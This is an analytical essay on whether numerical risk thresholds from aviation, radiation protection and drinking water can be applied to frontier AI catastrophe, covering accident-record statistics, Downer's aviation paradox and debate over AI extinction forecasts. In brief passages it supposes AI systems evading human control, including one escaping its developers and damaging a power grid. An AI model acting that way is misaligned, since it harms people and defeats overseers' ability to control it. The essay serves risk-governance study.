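# Why risk levels from aviation, radiation and drinking water do not transfer directly to frontier AI catastrophe

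## Risk levels in aviation, radiation and drinking water, and the AI catastrophe they are compared with

Aviation, radiation protection and drinking-water regulation each use a *sector risk level*, a numerical limit or target for the risk that aircraft, radiation sources or water supplies may impose on people. Researchers and governments have begun to ask whether the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have to meet a similar limit or target, because some of them fear AI accidents or attacks on a larger scale than any aircraft could cause. A common objection is that sector risk levels are based on long experience of accidents and on instruments that measure exposure, and that nobody has either for an AI catastrophe.

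### Risk, rate and tolerability

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. General management standards define risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes beneficial effects. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the safety definition. It defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on both the likelihood and severity of harm, so a probability such as "one in a billion" is incomplete without a stated severity.

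A *tolerable* risk is one that a regulator permits, usually on conditions, without calling it good. In its *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) uses "tolerable" for the daily intake of a contaminant and "acceptable" for that of a food additive, because an additive is put there for a purpose and a contaminant usually has none. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, safety practice generally permits a risk only if the operator keeps reducing it as far as is reasonable. This duty is called *optimisation*, better known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) or ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable).

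Numbers like these are rates, which give the expected number of events per unit of exposure. The probability that an event ever happens also depends on the total exposure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ over an exposure T, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small. For example, if an airliner type has 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours in all. A fault with a rate of one in a billion per hour then has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet. A passenger who spends 1,000 hours aboard has about a one in a million chance of experiencing the same fault.

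By contrast, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe usually describes a single event and has no unit of exposure. Comparing it with a rate requires choosing a unit, such as per year, per model or per hour of use. Koessler and colleagues trace much of the risk to a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, so "per decision" is a natural candidate. The choice of unit affects how strict a limit is. With fifty releases a year, a limit of one in a million per release allows a risk of about one in 20,000 per year, fifty times what a limit of one in a million per year would allow.

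### The three sector risk levels

The aviation number applies to a *failure condition*, an effect on the aircraft or on people caused by one or more failures or errors. US regulations require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), equates those words with an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight-hour. Engineers usually calculate this average by dividing the probability of the failure during a typical flight by the length of the flight in hours. A fault with a four-in-a-billion chance of occurring during a four-hour flight therefore averages one in a billion per hour, even if it can occur only at landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure by dividing a target for the whole aircraft among about a hundred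 failure conditions. The figure is a guideline with no legal force of its own. A result of three in a billion can still pass, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to satisfy the FAA. The FAA asked an advisory committee to harmonise the American rule and guidance with the European equivalents.

Radiation limits come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an advisory body that adopted its general recommendations in March 2007 after eight years of discussion (ICRP, 2007). ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the main limits as 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for members of the public and, for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for how harmful the radiation is to the body. The limits are stated as yearly doses and leave the probability of cancer implicit. For workers,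 the ICRP judged a lifetime dose of about 1 sievert (1,000 mSv) tolerable, which is equal to fifty years at 20 mSv, as the Health Physics Society, a professional body, explains. The limits cover planned exposures above natural background and exclude patients in medical care.

Of the three sectors, radiation has the most visible international institutions. Seven other international organisations co-sponsor the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources*. Even so, the United States still allows workers 50 mSv every year without averaging over several years, according to ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison*, a table from a group concerned with radiation safety in hospitals. Optimisation, the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), is supposed to push doses well below the limits. In July 2026 the US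 Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop ALARA and leave the dose limits unchanged, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

For water, WHO publishes guideline concentrations, and governments decide what to write into national standards. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, where in theory any amount carries some risk, WHO normally sets the concentration at an upper-bound excess lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The calculation assumes that a person drinks the water for 70 years, and it treats each substance separately. In a city of a million people, that upper bound is ten extra cancers per substance over 70 years, or one every seven years. WHO warns that the figure is not a forecast, since the true risk is very probably lower and may approach zero. A government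 that prefers a risk of one in 10,000 or one in a million can multiply or divide the guideline concentration by ten, respectively. Water Online's *WHO Unveils Third Addendum To Guidelines For Drinking-Water Quality* (2026) covers the revised edition that WHO released in June 2026. The key updates listed for the new WHO *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* concern matters such as small supplies, microbes and pesticides, but not the cancer risk level.

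The aviation number is a machine's failure rate per hour, the radiation number is a dose per year, and the drinking water number is a cancer risk per lifetime, so ranking them by strictness requires further assumptions. The aviation number is also the same for a failure that kills two people as for one that kills four hundred.

### Frontier AI and the catastrophes in question

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. Koessler and colleagues take this definition from the British government and note that the frontier moves as models improve. Their examples from 2024, which include GPT-4, fell behind it long ago. An aircraft type stays the same for decades after certification, and a regulator can set a numerical risk level for it, whereas the class of frontier systems changes every few months.

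Discussion of AI catastrophe focuses mostly on mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. In mass-casualty misuse, people use an AI system to cause great harm, for instance by acquiring a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. In loss of control, AI systems evade human control and cause large-scale harm on their own, which Koessler and colleagues called more speculative at the time of writing. Misuse risk is easier to quantify. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that deploys a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

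The severity of the outcome matters at least as much as its cause. A *whole-population catastrophe* is an event that kills or permanently disempowers all or nearly all people at once. Humanity as a whole can recover from anything less, however dreadful. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would leave survivors who could investigate it, change the law and count the event in their statistics. A whole-population catastrophe would leave nobody able to do this, so it is a *one-shot risk*, one whose first occurrence leaves no chance to learn and try again.

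Misuse and loss of control can each cause either a recoverable disaster or an unrecoverable one. If an AI system escaped its developers and damaged a power grid before engineers shut it down, that would be a loss of control but a recoverable disaster. A pathogen engineered by someone misusing AI might kill thousands of people or, in the extreme case, nearly everyone. An argument about "AI risk" in general may therefore hold for one severity and fail for the other.

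Readers may also misunderstand the word "catastrophic". FAA guidance calls a failure condition "catastrophic" if it would cause multiple fatalities, meaning two or more. Aviation's figure of "one in a billion for catastrophic failure" is for losing an aeroplane. A reader who meets it in a debate about human extinction could easily think aviation had already settled what probability is acceptable for the worst imaginable outcome.

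### Why people make the comparison

An aircraft manufacturer must show that a fault capable of killing two people is not expected to occur during the whole service life of the aircraft type. It seems perverse to ask less of a company whose product might kill everybody, which is part of the appeal of applying such risk levels to AI. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation and finds that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Developers must then demonstrate, under inspection, that they meet it. According to Özcan, AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves through voluntary commitments.

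That contrast is now somewhat weaker. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes risk acceptance criteria and requires a safety margin, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. But the code also lets a developer express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which is far less precise than a figure such as 10⁻⁹.

Some people want governments to go further and negotiate a single international risk level. Governments probably came closest at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Ministers there declared that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation, and 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Neither text contained a number. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies' commitments allowed thresholds based on model capabilities, safeguards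 or deployment contexts as well as estimates of risk. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities.

### The argument against transfer

Those who doubt that a sector number can simply move across to AI have an argument with a clear structure. A sector risk level means something, they say, because four conditions hold:

- Harm is frequent and observable, so people find out when an estimate is badly wrong.
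- There is an *accident record*, a count of failures together with the hours, flights or reactor-years in which they occurred, which turns the count into a rate.
- Regulators can pick out the exposed individuals and say roughly how much risk each of them bears.
- Inspectors can measure something physical, such as a dose or a concentration, and check it against the limit.

A whole-population catastrophe from AI meets none of the four conditions. It has never happened, so there are no cases to count. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about loss of control in particular, where the lack of relevant historical data hinders attempts to quantify the risk. A catastrophe of this kind would also affect everyone, leaving no unexposed group for comparison, and no instrument measures a model's danger the way a dosimeter measures a radiation dose. On this argument, the risk levels used in aviation,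 radiation and drinking water do not transfer to AI catastrophe.

Its weakest premise may be the one about the sectors. Drinking water plainly fails the first two conditions for the very chemicals to which the one-in-100,000 figure applies. WHO states that nobody can verify risks at such low exposures by experiment, and that the models behind the guideline values assume a straight line from very high doses in animals down to very low doses in people. What water does have is the fourth condition, since a laboratory can measure the concentration. Radiation is in a similar position at the bottom of the scale. At low doses it becomes far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

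Aviation fits the picture best, but only partly. The one-in-a-billion figure describes events that the FAA does not expect to occur during the life of an aircraft type, and a manufacturer has to argue that its design meets the figure before the type carries any passengers. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because so many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation that it considers the probabilities impossible to determine. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or demonstrate that the equipment is reliable. The guidance also excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that an analyst has to consider. The one-in-a-billion figure was therefore never a limit on what terrorists do with an aircraft, and it offers little precedent for a limit on what they do with an AI model, whatever it might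 mean for loss of control.

The premise about AI is also too sweeping, at least for recoverable harms. Databases already collect AI incidents, although Ziosi and colleagues complain that reporting is voluntary. They also describe nine quantitative models of cyberattack risk, built by starting from how attacks go without AI and then estimating what AI adds. These sources provide some evidence, though less than a record of accidents per flight-hour would. It is harder to say how much we can learn from them about an event that kills everyone.

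The "because" in the argument holds only if the four conditions are necessary for a meaningful number. If they only make a number easier to trust, then a number without them might be less reliable but still worth having, which is roughly how WHO treats its cancer figure. "Transfer" is also ambiguous. It can mean copying the value, so that AI developers would have to show that they meet a limit of one in a billion per hour of some activity. It can also mean copying the practice, in which a public authority states in advance how much risk it will permit and somebody has to show that the product stays below it. A person could think copying the value is absurd and still want to copy the practice.

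## How accident records support a very small probability

Dividing the number of accidents by the amount of use gives an estimate of the probability of an accident. If airliners of some type crash four times in 40 million flights, the best estimate of the risk is one crash in 10 million flights. If there have been no crashes, this method gives a risk of zero, which is not credible because a machine that has not failed yet may still fail. A machine may have no recorded accidents because it is very safe or because it has rarely been used, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much use the record covers.

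### What zero failures can establish

Statisticians can use a record with no failures to estimate how high the true risk could plausibly be. Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than 3/n, n trials in a row without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 300 safe landings, the upper bound is 1%. The real risk may be far smaller, but 300 landings are too few to show whether it is.

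The same rule works for hours of use. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a single aircraft would have to fly about 3 billion hours without the failure in question, which would take some 340,000 years. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives 114,000 years, or a billion hours, a figure taken from the computer scientist John Rushby. The longer test gives more confidence. An aircraft with a true rate of exactly one in a billion has a 37% chance of getting through a billion hours without failing, so that many hours without a failure is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. Flying a thousand identical aircraft at once would cut the 340,000 years to 340.

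Ordinary service does not easily provide enough hours either. The fleet of 5,000 airliners in the earlier example flies only 300 million hours in its lifetime. If a particular failure never happens in that time, the upper bound on its rate is one in 100 million per hour, ten times the FAA's figure. The older European counterpart of the FAA guidance was stricter about a single part whose failure would be catastrophic. Service experience without that failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough", and the manufacturer had to argue that the failure was not a practical possibility.

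### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, in the 1960s, rather than to any such test. The British Civil Aviation Authority took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. It reasoned that systems in the new aircraft should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. At first it set only this total limit. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the values.

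The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same arithmetic in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. It attributes the one-per-million rate to historical evidence and admits that regulators chose the hundred failure conditions "arbitrarily". The usual account of the figure is therefore correct, but its three inputs differ in quality. The accident rate is based on accident records, the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems is rough, and regulators chose the number of failure conditions for convenience. If an aircraft had a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one serious accident per million hours, the same rate as all causes together had produced before.

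The reasoning also starts from aviation's existing safety record. Regulators asked that new aircraft be no worse than existing ones, and nobody worked out from first principles how many deaths the public ought to tolerate. A technology with no established accident rate cannot start this way and would have to start from a judgement about tolerable risk, as the WHO does for carcinogens in water.

The FAA also does not treat the values as goals for the accident rate. It applies them only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and experience showing that a failure can happen outweighs a calculated probability of one in a billion.

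### Recent accident rates

Flying is now much safer than the rate of one accident per million hours used in the derivation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, on 38.7 million flights. The counts differ, even for fatal accidents, because the two organizations include different events.

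Fatal accidents have become so rare that one year's count is a noisy measure of the underlying rate. With four events, the 95% range for that rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.27 per million departures, and the 2024 rate is at the top of that range. The 60% improvement that ICAO reported could therefore be chance. Deaths are noisier still. They rose from 296 to 387 while fatal accidents fell, because one crash killed 260 people. Longer periods are more informative. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes Willie Walsh, the head of IATA, comparing one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 with one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

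These rates largely confirm the overall limit from which the one-in-a-billion figure derives, which is one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. If flights last two hours on average, airlines flew about 76 million hours in 2025, and the limit would have allowed seven or eight such accidents. ICAO counted four fatal accidents that year and IATA counted eight, from all causes, including pilot error and weather.

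Accident records do not confirm the figure for any single failure condition. At the 2025 level of traffic, the world's airliners would need about forty years to fly 3 billion hours, and different aircraft types do not share the same systems. The total rate can also be within its limit when one condition exceeds its share. For example, if one failure condition has a rate of 20 in a billion per hour and the other 99 have rates of 0.5 in a billion each, the total is about 70 in a billion. This is within the limit of 100 in a billion, although the first condition is at twenty times its share.

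Over the 300 million hours of the fleet above, that one condition would cause about six accidents. Investigators would probably identify it after the first or second and have it fixed. So engineers' confidence in individual systems comes less from the crash rate than from investigating why each aircraft crashed.

### The aviation paradox

Engineers can measure the reliability of most equipment from its record in use. An army knows how often its rifles jam because soldiers have fired them. An airliner needs approval before it has any such record, so the manufacturer has to predict its reliability. Downer argues that the official method of prediction ought not to work.

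Engineers can support a very small probability of failure by testing components and multiplying their failure probabilities. They give an aircraft *redundancy*, meaning spare components that can take over when others fail. If a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent ones have a one in 100 million chance of both failing. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the first number, and the second is calculated from it. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build reliable computers from vacuum tubes that often failed.

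The very small probability of several components failing together depends on their failures being independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and the crew restarted them only after descending below the ash cloud. Until then the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back one another up. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down after receiving a number too large for it to process. Control passed to an identical backup computer, which had shut down for the same reason milliseconds earlier.

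Multiplying the failure probabilities of two components can greatly understate the chance of losing both if their failures are even slightly dependent. Suppose each component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and in 1% of cases whatever stops the first also stops the second. The chance of losing both is then about one in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure. To correct the calculation, engineers would need to measure how often the components fail together, but joint failures are so rare that they would again have too few test hours.

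Tests have a further weakness, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. Nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. To test whether an engine can survive bird strikes, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in 10,000 hours. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability requires engineers to foresee circumstances ten times rarer. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, a very slight mismatch between test and reality can matter more than everything the engineers measured.

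Jetliners fly for decades and crash about as rarely as the calculations imply, even though it seems that nobody could predict such reliability, or build it, since an engineer cannot design out a weakness they cannot foresee. Downer resolves this paradox by arguing that regulators' knowledge really comes from the records of earlier aircraft rather than from tests and models. In effect, regulators reason more like insurers than physicists. They look up how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new type to be about as reliable as the old.

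That reasoning needs plenty of *service experience*, meaning hours and flights in which rare combinations of circumstances could occur. It also needs *design stability*, Downer's term for keeping new designs so close to old ones that the old accident record still applies. According to Downer, manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. They did not adopt fly-by-wire controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades, although they stood to gain a lot from the savings in weight and fuel.

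With these two practices, an engineer can predict that a new aircraft will be as safe as the last. Making it safer takes a third, which the historian Edward Constant named *recursive practice* and which means investigating failures and applying the lessons to the next design. The standard example is the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, and investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows and cracked the metal. Pressure tests had missed this because they imperfectly reproduced some flight conditions. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. This kind of learning depends on designs staying stable, because the lesson is very specific and would be of little use to a manufacturer who stopped building pressurised metal tubes with windows.

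A later case shows how long a mistake can stay hidden. Boeing had divided the skin of the 737 into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, so that a tear would open one small flap and let the pressure out safely. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, killing a flight attendant. Salt water had seeped between the sheets of metal, and cracks had spread from the rivets. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that happens because a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false. Such accidents should be more common in innovative designs, where more of the beliefs are untested.

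### How far the explanation holds

Official documents support part of this account, and make the practice look less hidden than Downer suggests. EASA accepts a "statement of similarity" as one way to show that flight-deck equipment complies, and warns that two features approved separately may not be compatible in one cockpit. One question in the FAA's flowchart for deciding how much analysis a system needs is whether the system and its installation resemble a previous design. If they do, the manufacturer verifies the similarity.

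What counts as a stable design is more open to dispute. Downer concedes that Slayton and Spinardi found many aviation engineers who regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. If those engineers are right, aviation has made at least one large change without losing its safety record, and design stability allows more change than the term suggests. The FAA offers a rival explanation, crediting the record to fail-safe design, in which no single failure may bring down the aircraft, combined with engineering judgement and the numerical guidance. A manufacturer could apply those principles to an unfamiliar machine.

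Concorde comes close to a test between the two. It was certified under the standard that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from, including the fail-safe principle, but it resembled no earlier airliner. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour on a delta wing, needed special heat-resistant alloys, and had a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. Fourteen entered service and made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed on take-off from Paris in July 2000. Downer compares this record with some 232 million flights by the Boeing 737 over the same period and concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional jets. The 737 figure implies more than eight million flights a year and may be too high, but halving it would hardly affect the comparison.

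Concorde's one crash in about 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, but a single event gives a very imprecise estimate. The 95% range runs from about one crash in 2 million flights to one in 9,000, a spread of more than two hundredfold. For an airliner type with a hundred crashes, the same method would give a range of only about a fifth either way. If Concorde had been as safe as an ordinary jet with one fatal crash per million flights, it would still have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once. Downer is therefore probably right that it was more dangerous, but it may just have been unlucky, and the count alone cannot show that novelty was the reason. Some evidence for novelty is that Concorde grouped several engines in a single housing, which regulations forbid in other jetliners, and Downer lists this among the factors that contributed to the crash.

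Before the crash, Concorde had flown for twenty-four years without a fatal accident. Because it had made fewer than 50,000 flights, the 3/n rule could at best exclude a crash rate above one in 17,000 flights, which would be very high for an airline. Many people nonetheless took the record as proof that Concorde was safe.

Aviation regulators are nevertheless willing to apply the number to new kinds of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to hold eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off vertically, to one in a billion per hour when they carry passengers over congested areas. eVTOLs have no long line of near-identical predecessors. If Downer is right, the figure will at first be a standard for the calculations rather than a well-supported forecast of how often eVTOLs will crash. Regulators can accept that partly because they can ground a fleet after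 its first accident, as they did with Concorde for over a year.

An old record can also lose its relevance while the design stays the same, because it is evidence about the people who build and maintain the aircraft as well as about the design. In January 2024 a door plug panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer is cautious about drawing large conclusions from one event, but he reads this one as a sign that Boeing's culture had changed. He argues that regulators can never fully write down or audit the habits behind aviation's record, since even the phrase "light modification" needs interpreting.

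### Counting AI releases as trials

Suppose developers have released 100 frontier AI models and none has caused a whole-population catastrophe. If each release counts as a trial, the upper bound on the risk is 3% per release. That bound offers very little comfort, because at 50 releases a year, a true risk of 3% per release would give a 78% chance of catastrophe within the year. To support an upper bound of one in a million per release, developers would need 3 million releases without a catastrophe, which would take 60,000 years at the same pace.

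Counting risk per request, a smaller unit, does not solve the problem. A model that answered a billion requests a day without a catastrophe would have 3 billion clean trials after three days. If those trials were independent and each tested the model properly, the rule would put the risk below one in a billion per request, the same figure as in aviation. But every copy of the model has the same flaws, much as Ariane's two computers did, and the circumstances that set off a flaw in one copy may set it off in many. Most requests are also poor tests. Translating a menu safely is not evidence of a model's restraint or incapacity, because the task gives it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

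It is also hard to say when a release has finished without a catastrophe. A flight ends when the aircraft lands, but a released model stays in use, people connect it to new tools, and others can alter it years later if its developer has published the weights. Some of the hundred clean trials may therefore be unfinished.

Even the 3% bound holds only if the next release carries the same risk as the previous hundred. Airliner manufacturers change as little as they can from one type to the next, but AI developers release a model largely because it can do things the last one could not, and those new abilities are what people worry about. Suppose only the five latest models are capable enough to cause a whole-population catastrophe. The other 95 are then irrelevant, and the exact upper bound from five trials is 45% per release (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few). If the next model is the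 first with the dangerous ability, there are no relevant trials and the record sets no upper bound on its risk.

Successive AI models may have much of their design in common, perhaps more than two nuclear reactors do. Experience with older models is therefore good evidence about how often a fault will appear in the next one if the fault comes from a training method that developers have used for years, but it is poor evidence about a failure that requires an ability the older models lacked. A developer could keep a model unchanged for a decade and gather a respectable record of use, but the record would apply to that model and its near copies, and regulators usually have to decide about the next model.

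## Giving a probability to an event that has never happened

Without a relevant accident record, a probability of AI catastrophe has to be based on something other than past accidents. An *inductive* probability comes from counting how often something happened in similar past cases, as when an insurer sets a driver's premium from other drivers' crashes. A *deductive* probability comes from a model of how something works, as when someone calculates, without throwing any dice, that two dice show a double six one time in 36. A *subjective* probability is a person's degree of belief, which may draw on counting, a model, or reasoning the person cannot fully explain.

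Induction requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases considered similar enough to the new one to give its probability. The insurer could use everyone who drives in the same city, everyone of the same age or everyone with the same car, and would get a different rate each time. Every case belongs to many classes, and the data do not determine which one to use. This is known as the reference-class problem. It is small for most airliners because their designs change little, but Concorde could be classed with thousands of other jets or with the very few other supersonic airliners.

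### The case against numbers for AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any published probability of human extinction from AI. They consider inductive, deductive and subjective bases for such numbers and think all three fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that induction can't give a probability for human extinction from AI because nothing in the record resembles it. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difficulty of finding a reference class is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate might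 shift by 20% depending on the choice of data, a country's exit from the euro is much harder to classify, and extinction from AI is harder still.

The probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be deduced, because there is no theory to deduce it from. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption very shaky, and even if it were true, it could not be used to estimate the probability of loss of control.

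The remaining option is to rely on people's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

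Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could collect a track record long enough to show which forecasters to believe, and they support this with a thought experiment about scoring. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does.

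Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, how many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better average score than G?

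F and G differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%. On those events, F's expected advantage is on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score, which squares an already small error. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to about 0.0001 and 0.000001, respectively. Luck moves a single score by about 0.3, and averaging over n forecasts divides that effect by only the square root of n. Reducing the effect of luck safely below F's average advantage therefore takes about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

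These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both equally wherever they agree and cancels out, so about 100,000 shared forecasts would be enough under either rule. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, since G would expect ten to happen and only about five would. Exaggerated fear of rare events is therefore easier to detect than the thought experiment suggests. But a thousand rare events that resolve within a few years would have to be things like bank failures and earthquakes, and a forecaster who does well on those may still know nothing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately, arguing that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. This seems the stronger of their two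 objections to track records.

They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of a range, because a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong suffers an infinite penalty. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because an estimate near the high end can be unbiased. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%.

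Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict AI development has to justify the numbers. In aviation the manufacturer bears that burden, so a reader who thinks AI should work like aviation will find this step of their argument the least persuasive.

### Why asteroids are different

No human record describes an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can plot how often they occur against the energy they release. Impacts become rarer at a regular rate as their energy increases, so scientists can extend the curve to sizes that nobody has seen. If, for illustration, impacts became ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, an impact with a million times the energy of one that happens every year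 would happen about once in a million years. Scientists can use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an expert estimate of about one large impact in a billion years.

Estimates of the probability of a large asteroid impact are extrapolations, as WHO's cancer figures are. They are credible because the same physical process produces small and large impacts, and because asteroids do not react to what people do. The probability of an AI catastrophe, however, depends partly on how developers and governments respond to warnings, including published forecasts, so an alarming forecast could lead them to make a catastrophe less likely than it predicted.

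### Replies from forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. Forecasters who defend such numbers mostly argue that the alternatives are worse. "Very unlikely" can mean 10% to one reader and one in a million to another, and a number at least makes the disagreement visible. Forecasters can also revise a number as evidence arrives. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still predicting that it would not. The invasion began on 24 February. But wars have many precedents and this question was settled within weeks, so the example supports forecasting in general more than forecasts of extinction.

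A better reply is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. That judgement compares the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions, and it lacks a reference class, as do the forecasts they reject.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay argues that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, rough expert estimates are the only evidence available. The comparison gives AI forecasters only limited support, because shuttles had already flown 24 times and the engineers could examine the parts that came back.

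Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction, which is the most direct answer to the claim that none exists. The table gives the results for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
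| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction from one | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | about 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

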